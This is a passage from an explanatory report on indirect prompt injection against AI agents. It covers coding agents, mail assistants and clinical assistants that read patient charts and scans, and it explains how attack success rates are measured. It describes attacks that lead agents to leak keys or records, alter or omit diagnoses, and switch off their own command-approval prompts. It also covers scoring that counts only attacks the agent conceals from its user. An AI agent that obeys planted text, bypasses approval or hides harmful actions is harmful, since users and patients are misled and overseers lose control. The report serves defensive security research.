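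A laboratory test from July 2026 more closely resembles an attack through tickets. Vaughan (2026), in *IssueTrojanBench*, reports that Singh, Yang and Chen of Concordia University turned six issues from two real open-source projects into 696 malicious variants for coding agents to work on. The reported attack success rate was 79 percent. Vaughan highlights AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions for coding agents, as a target. An attacker who gets an agent to alter that file could also influence later sessions.

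The 79 percent is hard to compare with the 19 percent that Nakibly and Babo measured for one small model, because the Concordia researchers designed their attacks for a test, while Nakibly and Babo used attacks they found. The 696 variants also derive from only six issues, so they are much less varied than 696 separate issues would be.

*Beyond the Payload* (August 2026), a test of poisoned repositories, shows more about what makes an attack work. The attacker's text was in a configuration file when the user asked the agent to prepare the project's environment, and in a test file when the user asked it to run the tests or fix a bug. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded when the user made a plain request.

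| What the user asked for | Codex with GPT-5.4 | Codex with GPT-5.5 | OpenCode with GPT-5.4 | Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare the environment | 31.0 | 25.0 | 17.1 | 5.6 |
| Run the tests | 51.3 | 45.0 | 11.8 | 12.5 |
| Fix a bug | 5.0 | 15.0 | 0.0 | 2.6 |

The first and third columns both use GPT-5.4, but in different coding programs. When the user asked for the tests, attacks succeeded more than four times as often in Codex as in OpenCode. The success rate therefore depends on the whole product, and a single figure for GPT-5.4 would have hidden most of this difference.

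The user's request mattered at least as much. With Codex and GPT-5.4, attacks placed in a test file succeeded about half the time when the user asked the agent to run the tests, and one time in twenty when the user asked it to fix a bug. This is probably because running tests already means executing the file's contents, so an extra command looks like part of the task.

The wording of the request had a smaller and less consistent effect. A vague request full of typos raised Claude Code's rate for preparing the environment from 5.6 to 14.3 percent, while a terse request lowered the rate for Codex with GPT-5.4 from 31.0 to 17.5 percent.

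In tests where Codex with GPT-5.5 received a plain request, attacks succeeded in 45.0 percent of cases and the agent raised an alert in 2.5 percent, so users could not rely on a warning. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, which may well do better.

### Where a person could step in

| Path | Who can write | What the agent can do | Where a person checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email to an assistant that searches mail and files | Anyone who has the address | Retrieve private material and, in EchoLeak, pass it to an outsider | Nowhere before the data leaves |
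| Email to an assistant that summarises | Anyone who has the address | Mislead its user | The user decides whether to open the email, after reading the summary |
| Email to an agent in a finance mailbox | Anyone who has the address | Forward an invoice, or more if it has payment tools | Often before payment, less often before forwarding |
| Issue or pull request to a project's own agent | Usually anyone with a GitHub account | Label, comment or review, using whatever keys it holds | Before a change enters the code, but not before the agent reads it |
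| File in a repository to a developer's coding agent | The repository's owner, or a contributor whose change the owner accepted | Run commands on the developer's computer | Before each command, unless the developer has turned approval off |

Attackers can plant text most easily in emails and public issues. Files in a repository are the hardest place to plant it, at least if the repository belongs to a careful project, but an attacker can instead publish their own repository and wait for a developer to copy it. An attack through a repository can also give the attacker more access, since a coding agent on a developer's computer can often do more than an assistant in a mailbox.

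Most of these attack paths involve a person at some point, but often not when that person could stop the attack. Maintainers review a pull request before accepting it because the traditional danger is bad code entering the project. The attack that Guan disclosed does its damage earlier, while the agent is reading the pull request. Even if a maintainer correctly rejects the request later, the keys may already have been stolen.

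Asking the user to approve each command before it runs is better timed, provided the agent cannot turn approval off. Maloyan and Namiot describe a flaw in GitHub Copilot, CVE-2025-53773, in which text in an issue or a code comment could lead Copilot to change its own settings so that later commands ran without approval. Microsoft fixed it in August 2025 by requiring the user to turn on automatic approval explicitly.

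The problem has since appeared elsewhere. Eftsure's *Can your AI agents be manipulated into sending money*, from a company that sells protection against payment fraud, describes a flaw in Kiro, Amazon's coding tool. Text on an ordinary web page could rewrite the agent's configuration and run code on the developer's machine, despite an approval prompt meant to prevent this. Eftsure also cites a July 2026 report by The Hacker News about Microsoft's Azure DevOps, another service for managing code. An outsider's comment in a code review request could redirect the service's agent, which then acted with the reviewer's access.

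Some projects also store the results of their checks where outsiders can write. About two thirds of the 2,281 pieces of hidden text that Nakibly and Babo confirmed in issues, pull requests and comments were notes that projects used to coordinate their own agents, for example to claim a task or hand it over. Anyone who can comment can forge such a note. In 10 projects, 47 of these notes recorded that somebody had approved a change or that a check had been bypassed.

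## Attacks through patient records

Hospital staff also coordinate their work through notes in the patient chart that record what somebody has checked or decided. A doctor on the night shift may change a treatment because of a note from a colleague in another hospital whom they have never met. An AI assistant that reads the chart has to rely on the same notes, and some of the text in them comes from people outside the hospital.

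### How text gets into a chart

A patient's chart includes referral letters and copies of old records from other clinics, as well as the patient's own messages and questionnaires. In an opinion article, *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026) say an attacker could use imported notes and outside documents to plant instructions for an assistant that writes clinical notes. The article doesn't report any test of this attack.

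Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) note in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* that an outside radiologist's scans may reach the hospital on an unprotected disc or through a server. A doctor looks at the anatomy in these scans, but a model that accepts images also reads any writing in them.

Software called an AI scribe can listen to a medical consultation and draft the doctor's note. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, a January 2026 analysis, describes a hypothetical attack in which hundreds of fake patients recite false histories, scribes copy these faithfully into charts, and hospitals later train models on the charts. This is training data poisoning, not prompt injection, but the same route would also carry a visitor's words to any AI assistant that opens the note, in a document with the doctor's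 name on it.

### Assistants that advise and assistants that act

Many clinical assistants only write text for a clinician to use. *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* describes a GPT-4 system that drafts parts of a discharge summary, built and tested on 52 hospital stays at a group of five London hospitals. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, GPT-4o selects up to seven earlier notes that seem relevant to an emergency patient's complaint, then writes a one-line summary. An attacker's text would have to be in one of the selected notes. Other assistants suggest billing codes.

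An assistant that can act needs more access. *PhysicianBench* (2026) tests agents in a simulated record system that uses FHIR, the standard by which commercial systems exchange health data. These agents can read clinical notes and create medication orders, referrals, appointments and messages to patients. Little public evidence exists on how often an attack on such an agent would succeed. Dziemian and colleagues included health care among the tool-use settings in their public competition. However, their attackers saw the conversation in advance and knew exactly which action to trigger, while an outsider writing to a hospital would know much less.

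Goh and colleagues recommend that a discharge assistant draft medication changes and a clinician approve them before the medication list is updated. This protects the patient only if the clinician compares the draft with the chart, because someone who reads only the draft can catch a strange dose but not a missing allergy.

In December 2025, Utah began a pilot in which patients with chronic conditions could renew some prescriptions through an AI system from the start-up Doctronic. According to Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026), the security firm Mindgard then tested Doctronic's public chatbot by giving it fake regulatory updates. The testers got it to triple a dose of the opioid OxyContin and to recommend methamphetamine as a treatment.

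In this case, the chatbot's own user manipulated it directly. However, according to SC Media, the altered dose could persist in a clinical note that the chatbot passed to a clinician for approval. If a patient did the same, the clinician's record would contain untrusted text.

Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told MedCity News (2026) that such text "doesn't authorize a prescription". The Utah pilot does not let the system issue new prescriptions, renew controlled substances or change a treatment plan, so it could not have supplied the extra OxyContin. These limits are a good answer to this particular test because they do not depend on the model's judgment. Human review is a less permanent protection. Axios described the pilot as allowing renewals without a doctor's direct sign-off, while according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026), a physician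 was reviewing every refill during the first phase.

### Writing inside medical images

Clusmann and colleagues published their experiment in *Nature Communications* in February 2025. They asked four models from 2024 to describe images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers, including liver scans, photographs of melanomas and microscope slides. In the attacks, they put text in the image, in the preceding image or in the request to try to make the model overlook the cancer. Across 594 attacks, every model became less reliable. The table gives the percentage of responses that missed the cancer.

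| Model | Without an attack | With an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35 | 70 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17 | 57 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 89 |
| Reka Core | 41 | 92 |

The study's attack success rates, from 33 to 67 percent, roughly equal the gap between the two columns. This is a fair way to count because it excludes misses that would have happened without the attack. The first column also shows that no hospital should have relied on these models to find cancer, even without an attacker.

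Clusmann and colleagues had a second copy of the model look for malicious content and correct the first answer. This did not help Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core. Telling the model to behave ethically reduced the success rate of attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8 to 27.8 percent, but it did not help the other three.

Every patient in that study had cancer, so it could not test whether an attack can also make a model report something that is not there. Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) tested for both missed and false findings in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, giving four models 100 short clips from operations and endoscopies. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate and the most resistant, but its accuracy fell from 80 to 45 percent when misleading text accompanied the video.

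A closer test of bleeding used ten video clips that showed it and ten that did not. False text in the video raised the share of bleeding cases that Gemini 2.5 Pro missed from zero to 23 percent. Qwen 2.5-VL, an open model from Alibaba, correctly reported no bleeding 70 percent of the time without an attack and 3 percent with one. Twenty clips are too few for precise rates, but a drop as large as Qwen's is unlikely to be due to chance.

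In an operating theatre, the attacker would probably have to break into the connection between the camera and the model. A scan from outside the hospital is a more worrying route because the hospital has asked for it and expects to open it.

### An experiment without a record

*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025, *JAMA Network Open*) reports an alarming figure of 94.4 percent, but the experiment used no patient records. It simulated conversations between a patient and a chatbot, and software altered the patient's message before it reached the model, as a malicious browser extension might.

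One study tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku on 12 scenarios, running each three times with the attack and three times without it. The models gave the unsafe recommendation in 102 of 108 attacked conversations and 4 of 108 normal ones. Two turns later, after a question about safety, the recommendation persisted in 75 of the 108 attacked conversations. A smaller test in October 2025 used newer models and a single scenario, in which the attacker tried to make the model recommend thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended it in all five attempts, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in four of five.

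The attacker's text was part of the user's own message, and developers train models to give user messages more authority than documents. The 94.4 percent figure therefore can't be used as an estimate for text in a chart. It is more relevant to patients who use chatbots at home, since no clinician in the simulation saw the advice first.

### A working health-record application

*Why Trust Your Agent?* (Kearns, 2026) reports the test closest to ordinary hospital software, in which Kearns attacked an application that writes medical reports from synthetic records of hospital visits. In one set of attacks, the malicious text was in free-text fields, which an attacker might write to through a staff account or another system that feeds the record. Kearns ran these attacks in May and June 2026 on five small, cheap models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini.

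In the original design, a single agent had access to all the tools. Kearns replaced it with several agents that each received only the data and tools for one part of the job, and added a detector and a list of permitted tool calls. The success rate of attacks through free-text fields fell from 42 to 25 percent.

That average combines attacks with different goals, and the redesign did not work equally well against all of them. Kearns also planted text in the reference material that the application searches. Across attacks through free-text fields and through this material, the redesign cut the success rate of those that tried to disclose data, misuse tools or replace the report from 21.7 to 2.5 percent. Patient records leaked seven times in the original design and never in the new one. But attacks through free-text fields that tried to change the reported Covid-19 diagnosis succeeded 23 times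 out of 30 before the redesign and 22 times after it.

The report-writing agent's job is to state a diagnosis, so an attacker who wants a different diagnosis needs no extra access. The agent is also supposed to use the free-text fields as clinical material. Two of the attack texts resembled physicians' notes, and they succeeded against every model in both designs.

Kearns scored all the results alone, ran each attack once per model, and sorted the attacks by goal only after seeing the results. A larger model might also do better. But these limits don't easily explain a difference as big as the one between 2.5 percent and 73 percent (22 out of 30). Kearns suggests having ordinary software copy test results into the finished report so that no model can change them, but has not tested this.

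### Orders, opinions and false findings

An attacker could add a false finding to a chart, such as "Potassium 2.9," which would mislead a model without giving it an order. They could also imitate a clinical judgment, such as "Give potassium and repeat the test tomorrow," which is more than a bare fact but is addressed to other clinicians rather than to software.

A separate line of research tests whether models accept false details or get distracted by irrelevant ones, not whether they follow an outsider's instructions. *The Model Knows Better* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026) cites studies from 2025 and 2026 in which Omar and colleagues found that models accepted false details in clinical notes as true. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review of such tests, includes a 2024 study by Safrai that added small talk to medical exam questions.

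Sakib and colleagues took 591 questions from MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and added a passage to each case in favour of a wrong answer. Two of their eight kinds of passage contained an order to the model, and the other six were meant to persuade it, for example by reporting that a team of specialists had agreed on the wrong treatment.

One experiment tested whether several models discussing a case would catch what a single model missed. With Qwen3.8-27B, attacks succeeded in 28.7 percent of cases against a single model and 26.8 percent against a discussion system called MDAgents. With Llama-3.3-70B, attacks succeeded more often against MDAgents, at 60.9 percent compared with 52.2 percent for the single model. These rates count only questions that the system answered correctly without an attack. Discussion helps when some participants have not made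 the mistake, but here they had all read the same passage.

The best existing defences stopped both kinds of order against MDAgents, but the note about specialists still succeeded in 31 percent of cases with Qwen and 44 percent with Llama. Most of these defences look for text that gives instructions to a model, and this note contained none.

The models had the medical knowledge to reject most of the passages that misled them. When Sakib and colleagues took cases in which a system had followed the added passage and asked the same model to check that passage against the patient's findings, it rejected the passage 84 to 89 percent of the time. They used this result to build a defence that separates findings from judgments, checks each judgment against the findings alone, deletes any that fail, and has the system decide again. The defence reduced attack success on MedQA to between 4 and 7 percent.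 In a smaller test, an attacker who could rewrite the text up to five times after seeing the system's answers succeeded in 27 to 35 percent of cases.

### What a filter takes out

The safest filter would remove all free text. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* (November 2026) describes a design for a bedside warning system whose model receives only numbers and terms from fixed lists, such as vital signs, laboratory values and current drugs. This blocks attackers who can only write notes. The design suits a system that watches for deterioration. But roughly 80 percent of the electronic health record is free text, according to the London discharge study, so a discharge summary written without the notes would leave out most of what happened.

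Two of the detectors that Sakib and colleagues tested flag a whole record as suspicious, and the system then gives no answer. A clinician could then read the chart unaided, which is safe but slow. In an emergency department, the delay itself could cause harm, which might be enough for an attacker.

Deleting individual sentences is more precise, but it can remove true ones. To measure this, Sakib and colleagues added a true note that supported the right answer and ran their own defence on it. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

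| Question set | No note | True note | True note, with the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 89 | 98 | 93 |
| MedMisXpertQA, the hardest set | 37 | 83 | 52 |

On the hardest questions, the defence removed about two thirds of the benefit of the true note. It keeps an opinion only if the model can confirm it, so it does most of its damage on questions the model can't answer by itself. Those are the cases where a hospital would most want its assistant to use a specialist's opinion. Deleting every judgment from a suspicious record was worse, and lowered accuracy on the hardest questions to 40 percent.

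On cases with no added text, the defence changed only 0.2 percent of correct answers. It would probably change more in a hospital, because a real chart is full of colleagues' opinions, while an exam case consists mostly of findings. The defence also treats every finding as true, so somebody has to check with the laboratory to catch a value that an attacker has changed.

### Harm to a patient who is not the user

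The user of a clinical assistant is usually a clinician, but the patient is the one hurt by its mistakes. The patient may not know an assistant was involved and has little chance of noticing a mistake. The clinician could notice it but may have no reason to suspect one because, as Kearns points out, an altered report looks like a normal one.

Omitting information can be as dangerous as an unauthorised action. A scan report that omits a tumour delays treatment even if nobody orders the wrong thing. Checks on tool calls won't catch this, since the assistant makes no unusual call. Searching for suspicious text may not help either, because a filter can't find a sentence that has been removed. *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, a February 2026 study of falsified medical guidelines, inserted orders into 60 of the 500 guidelines it prepared for each model. Many of the others lacked something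 they should have contained, such as a drug warning or allergy information.

Failures also differ in severity. *MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) scored answers from 13 open models for clinical harm from 0 to 4, counting 2 or above as a successful attack and 3 or above as serious harm. Some defences reduced successful attacks but did not reduce serious harm by as much. A larger share of failures were moderate when the attacker's text was in a retrieved document than when it was in the user's question.

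Lee, Jang and Choi's rates need careful interpretation because another language model did the scoring, and about 27 percent of its verdicts on attacks were not in a usable format. They counted all of those verdicts as unsafe, which is cautious but raises the reported harm. Only 1,226 of the benchmark's 9,697 items are attacks.

### No known attack on a real chart

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public account of a real prompt injection in a patient's record. None of the experiments above took place in a hospital's live record system, and Mindgard's testers used a public chatbot.

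Hospitals report other incidents involving AI. *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data to unapproved AI* (Diaz, 2026) describes one in which an employee exposed the data. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) discusses AI agents that hospitals have not authorised. US hospitals must tell patients when their data is breached, so such cases tend to become public.

An attack that makes an AI agent leave a diagnosis out of a summary exposes nobody's data, so it would not trigger the duty to report a data breach. If the patient later came to harm, the cause would probably look like an ordinary clinical mistake. The lack of reported attacks is therefore weak evidence that nobody has tried one. It is somewhat better evidence that no attacker has used a chart to steal records on a large scale, because hospitals are more likely to discover and disclose a theft.

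There may also have been few attempts so far, because changing a stranger's diagnosis usually earns the attacker nothing, whereas invoice fraud has an obvious payoff. Exceptions include extortion and patients who want a particular drug. To look for such cases, a hospital would need a saved copy of exactly what the assistant read each time, because the chart may have changed since.

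## What an attack success rate measures

Public reports of successful attacks on real records are rare, so most evidence about how often prompt injection works comes from tests. Testers usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts or test scenarios in which the agent did what the attacker wanted.

Published rates can differ greatly even for the same model. The table lists six rates for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. Gray Swan, a security company, hosted the competition in the table and supplied the attacks for the other tests.

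| Test | What the rate counts | Rate (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Public competition | Successful attempts, out of all attempts | 0.5 |
| Public competition | Scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded | 35.1 |
| Collection of proven attacks | Success on a single attempt | 4.7 |
| Collection of proven attacks | Success within 100 attempts | 63.0 |
| Computer use, original attacker | Success within 200 attempts | 0.0 |
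| Computer use, stronger attacker | Success within 200 attempts | 78.6 |

These rates don't contradict each other. The testers counted different things, and some of them used much stronger attackers.

### What counts as a success

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats an attack success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on how testers define success and what they assume about the attacker. Comparing two rates makes sense only if they estimate comparable probabilities. For example, a higher survival rate after two years on a new drug than after three years on an older one doesn't show that the new drug is better. The paper identifies mismatches of this kind in well-known jailbreak studies, and testers can make the same mistake with prompt injection.

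Testers also have to decide whether each attack worked. Software can reliably check whether an agent deleted a file, but deciding whether a summary would mislead its reader takes judgment, and testers often leave that to another language model. In its late-2025 browser tests, Anthropic used a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the judge. Haiku sometimes counted a failed attack as a success but almost never missed a real one, so the published rates were probably a little too high. For its next Opus model, Anthropic replaced this judge with a software check.

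### Attempts, attacks read and scenarios broken

The most obvious denominator is the number of attempts, but the rate then depends on what counts as an attempt. In the public competition, participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging. They made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 of them and succeeded 8,648 times. Dziemian and colleagues divide by attempts, which gives a success rate of 3.2 percent across all models. Dividing by submissions would give 12.8 percent.

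Some attacks never reach the model. Suppose testers plant text on 1,000 web pages, the agent opens 500 of them, and the attack works on 40. The success rate is 4 percent of the attacks planted, or 8 percent of the attacks read. An agent that got lost and opened only 100 pages would look safe by the first measure, even if it obeyed a large share of what it read. Anthropic's browser tests therefore count only the injections that the model viewed. This rate is better for comparing how well models resist attacks, while the share of all planted attacks is closer to what an attacker would experience.

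A third denominator is the number of scenarios. A scenario consists of a user's task, a place where the attacker can write, and a harmful action the attacker wants. Testers count a scenario as broken if at least one attempt succeeds. In July 2026 Anthropic reported a coding test of its newer Claude Opus 5 with 40 scenarios and 200 attempts at each. Attacks succeeded in 0.56 percent of attempts, or about 45 times out of 8,000, but the successes were spread over 13 of the 40 scenarios.

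The scenario count is often more informative for a company worried about one particular harm, such as an agent leaking its customer list, because it shows how many of the attacker's goals were achievable at all. But the count can only rise as the attacker makes more attempts, so it is hard to interpret without the number of attempts.

### With and without safeguards

A tester can attack a bare model or the same model with its safeguards, such as detectors that scan what it reads. Testing the bare model shows how well its training taught it to resist attacks. Testing it with safeguards comes closer to testing the product people use, provided those safeguards are switched on in the product.

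In 2025, Anthropic tested attacks on Opus 4.5 during computer use, in which the agent works through a screen, mouse and keyboard. With extended thinking (lengthy reasoning before answering) turned off, safeguards cut the success rate for a single attempt from 0.71 to 0.32 percent. They cut the rate at which at least one of 200 attempts succeeded from 28.6 to 14.3 percent.

For the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking, safeguards lowered the single-attempt rate from 14.2 to 9.1 percent, but the rate within 200 attempts rose from 85.7 to 92.9 percent. The safeguards are unlikely to have helped the attacker. Within 200 attempts, attacks succeeded in 13 of 14 scenarios with safeguards and 12 without, and a difference of one scenario could easily be chance.

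### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can often send another email. Suppose every attempt has the same probability p of success, and the result of one attempt has no effect on the others. Then k attempts all fail with probability (1 - p)^k, and the probability of at least one success is:

1 - (1 - p)^k

Gray Swan's tests of Opus 4.5 show how far this formula can be trusted. The company runs an online arena where thousands of red-teamers refine attacks on leading models. It selected arena attacks that had worked on several models, then measured how often an attacker would succeed within 1, 10 and 100 attempts. The rates were 4.7, 33.6 and 63.0 percent, according to *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* (Willison, 2025), which transcribed them from Anthropic's launch chart.

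With p at 4.7 percent, the formula gives 38 percent after 10 attempts, which is fairly close to the measured figure. After 100 attempts it gives 99 percent, but the measured figure was only 63 percent.

The likely explanation is that scenarios differ in difficulty. Suppose that no attack in the collection works on 37 percent of the scenarios, and that each attempt on the others succeeds about 7.5 percent of the time. The average success rate for a single attempt is still 4.7 percent, but further attempts on the 37 percent always fail.

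| Attempts | All scenarios equally hard (percent) | 37 percent of scenarios resist everything (percent) | Measured (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 38 | 34 | 33.6 |
| 100 | 99 | 63 | 63.0 |

The 37 percent was chosen to match the final measurement, but nothing guaranteed that the figure for 10 attempts would also match. Real scenarios probably range more gradually from easy to hard. In any mix of easy and hard scenarios, attacks on the easy ones succeed early, so most of the later attempts go into the hard ones. Putting the average rate into the formula therefore overstates the attacker's chances whenever scenarios differ in difficulty.

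Attempts can also be too similar to count as independent, even within a single scenario. If an attacker sends ten slight variations of the same email, a model that ignores the first will probably ignore the rest.

The gap was larger in a coding test that Anthropic ran with Shade, a Gray Swan program that improves its attacks as it goes. Single attempts against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking succeeded 0.3 percent of the time. The formula would give 45 percent after 200 attempts, but Shade succeeded in only 10 percent of the scenarios. An attacker that learns from failure should do better than the formula if all scenarios are equally hard, so these scenarios must have differed greatly in difficulty.

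Readers can easily mistake the 63 percent figure for the share of attacks that work. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that rival models had attack success rates "as high as 92 percent" but did not give the number of attempts. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached that rate after 100 attempts, up from 12.5 percent after one.

The launch chart is also a poor guide to attacks through records. Its title refers to "prompt-injection style attacks", which may or may not include direct attacks by the user. Anthropic published results for indirect attacks alone and for a set that also included direct attacks and jailbreaks, and success rates were higher in the combined set. Newer Claude models resist so many of these attacks that Anthropic has stopped reporting the benchmark.

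Language models choose their words partly at random, so an attack can work once and then fail on the same model. *The Great Pretender* (2026), a study of jailbreaks, uses repeated runs to screen out lucky successes. Its standard becomes stricter as the number of runs goes from 1 to 10, and the success rate can drop sharply. "Ten attempts" may therefore mean ten chances to succeed in one study and a requirement to succeed consistently in another.

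The number of attempts a real attacker gets depends on the record. Someone who emails a stranger's AI assistant may never learn whether the attack worked, which makes the next one hard to improve, and each further email is another chance for somebody to notice. An attacker who can buy the same product may be able to practise on their own copy first, so a single email to the victim could be the result of hundreds of attempts.

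### The 2026 public competition

The largest public test of indirect prompt injection so far is the competition that Dziemian and colleagues reported in March 2026. Gray Swan ran it over three weeks with $40,000 in prizes. AI companies and the British and American governments' AI institutes took part in the project. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. They succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against every model.

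In 18 of the scenarios, the agent used tools in settings such as shopping, finance and health care. In another 15 it worked on code, and in the remaining eight it used a computer. Each scenario gave the attacker one place to write, such as a product review or a comment in a file. The harmful action was always related to the agent's current task. An agent asked to fix a bug, for example, might insert a security hole into the same project.

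In the email scenario described earlier, the attacker wants the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The attack had to pass two checks to count as a success. Software searched the agent's tool calls for a call that marked that message as read. A language model then scored the agent's final answer from 0 to 10 on one or more criteria, and the answer had to score above 7 on each.

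One of those criteria was always concealment, meaning that the answer must not reveal the injection or the harmful action. The organisers required this because users tend to look only at the final answer. If the assistant marks the message as read but still mentions the deadline, the user can open the message and meet the deadline. Counting that attempt as a failed attack makes sense, because the attacker wanted the user to miss the deadline.

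The requirement fits other attacks less well. If an agent sends a customer list to a stranger and then admits it, the stranger still has the list. Because of the requirement, the published rates understate how often agents took the harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro took it in about 16 percent of attempts, but only about half of those also passed the check on the final answer, so its published rate was 8.5 percent. Under a quarter of Opus 4.5's harmful actions passed that check, so it must have taken the harmful action in roughly 2 percent of attempts, about four times its published rate. Most scenarios used both checks, but seven used only the software check and two used only the language model check.

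Final attack success rates in the competition ranged from 0.5 percent for Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates exclude the four scenarios from a pilot round. Participants successfully attacked Opus 4.5 in 13 of the remaining 37 scenarios, in about 12,000 attempts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37, in about 19,600 attempts.

| Kind of scenario | Successful attempts, all models (percent) |
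|---|---|
| Tool use | 4.82 |
| Computer use | 3.13 |
| Coding | 2.51 |

Coding agents may not be safer in general. The organisers built the coding scenarios from real working sessions, while a language model simulated parts of some of the other scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that the real sessions looked more like what the models had seen in safety training.

More capable models were not reliably more resistant to attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, both score around 85 percent on a test of graduate-level science questions, but only 4.8 percent of attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a summary by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), suggests organisations could use such comparisons when choosing a model for an agent.

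### What the competition rates leave out

The participants had advantages that most real attackers lack. They knew the conversation and the target tool call in advance, including details such as the email's identifier. The organisers also asked vendors to turn off any filters and classifiers that normally protect their models. Most of the models ran without extended thinking. Dziemian and colleagues tested one model both with and without it, and that model resisted attacks better with extended thinking on.

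In other respects, the competition made the attacker's job harder. An attacker had to succeed with one piece of text in one turn, and could not respond to what the agent did. Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are in a single turn and warn against treating them as real-world frequencies.

The rates include every failed draft on the way to an attack that worked, so "upper bound" is a little too reassuring. Someone who already has a working attack can reuse it. When the researchers reran attacks that had succeeded against the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again on the same model. The 0.5 percent for Opus 4.5 therefore measures how hard it was to find a working attack, not how likely a proven attack is to work again.

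The competition ran each attempt only once, so some successes were luck, and some failures might have worked on a second run. Participants also chose which models and scenarios to attack, and about 50 of them produced 88 percent of the activity. Small differences between models therefore deserve little weight. But the gap between 0.5 and 8.5 percent is too large to dismiss for these reasons, particularly as most models faced similar numbers of attackers.

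Successes accumulated at a fairly steady pace against every model until the end. If participants had been running out of ways to attack, the pace should have slowed.

### Known attacks and new ones

A static test uses a fixed list of attacks collected beforehand. It is easy to repeat and lets testers compare models on the same attacks. An adaptive attack is one the attacker revises in response to the particular model or defence.

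CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025) reports tests of an agent based on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tests used AgentDojo, a public set of simulated tasks from researchers at ETH Zurich. The model was among the best at resisting the attacks known at the time, and the strongest of those attacks succeeded against it in 11 percent of attempts.

Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then used a random selection of tasks from a simulated office to develop new attacks for this model. They tested the attacks on office tasks they had set aside, so they could not have tailored their text to each test task. The strongest new attack succeeded 81 percent of the time. The attacks also worked in AgentDojo's simulated bank, travel service and workplace chat, which the red-teamers had not used to develop them.

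The model had been just as vulnerable when it scored 11 percent. A static test can contain only known attacks, but real attackers can use others. Developers can also train a model on the known attacks, or on similar ones, which may teach it to recognise them without making it much better at telling whose instructions to follow.

A list can also be too easy because its attacks were collected against a weaker model. After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues ran 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, an open model from Alibaba, almost never worked on Opus 4.5. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44 and 81 percent of the time. A tester who had only the Qwen attacks would have measured an attack success rate of about zero for Opus 4.5, even though participants had attacked it successfully in 13 scenarios.

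Adaptive tests can also become too easy. In Anthropic's 2025 computer-use test, the Shade attacker made 200 attempts at each scenario against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking and never succeeded. Anthropic then obtained a stronger version of the attacker from Gray Swan. Anthropic reported that this version succeeded against the same model, again with extended thinking, 28.0 percent of the time on a single attempt and 78.6 percent within 200 attempts. The earlier zero had therefore shown only that the first version was too weak. Anthropic expects lower rates in real use because the scenarios were simple, the model could always find the injected text, and Gray Swan had optimised the attacker against Claude.

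Averages can also combine harms of very different severity. CAISI looked separately at five malicious tasks, which succeeded 57 percent of the time on average. One was to send a harmless email to a stranger. Another was to send the user's five largest files to a stranger, delete the originals and demand a ransom. The average gives these tasks equal weight. A third task, downloading and running a malicious program, had a high success rate and can expose the whole computer.

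When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57 to 80 percent. If every task had been equally hard, the formula for repeated attempts would have given almost exactly 100 percent. Some tasks evidently remained difficult even with repeated attempts, and a defender would want to know which ones.

Willison (2026) describes a challenge in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his AI assistant and try to make it reveal a secret. The assistant used Claude Opus 4.6 and had instructions not to reveal secrets or run commands in response to emails. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and none succeeded.

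If all those 6,000 attempts had the same independent chance of success, that chance was probably below 1 in 2,000, because at 1 in 2,000 they would all fail only about 5 percent of the time. This is good evidence about the sort of attack that 2,000 curious people send to one assistant. But the calculation assumes that future attempts resemble the past ones, and a more skilled attacker's would not. Willison was surprised by the result but still advises against using such an assistant where an injection could cause irreversible damage.

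## Teaching models to tell instructions from information

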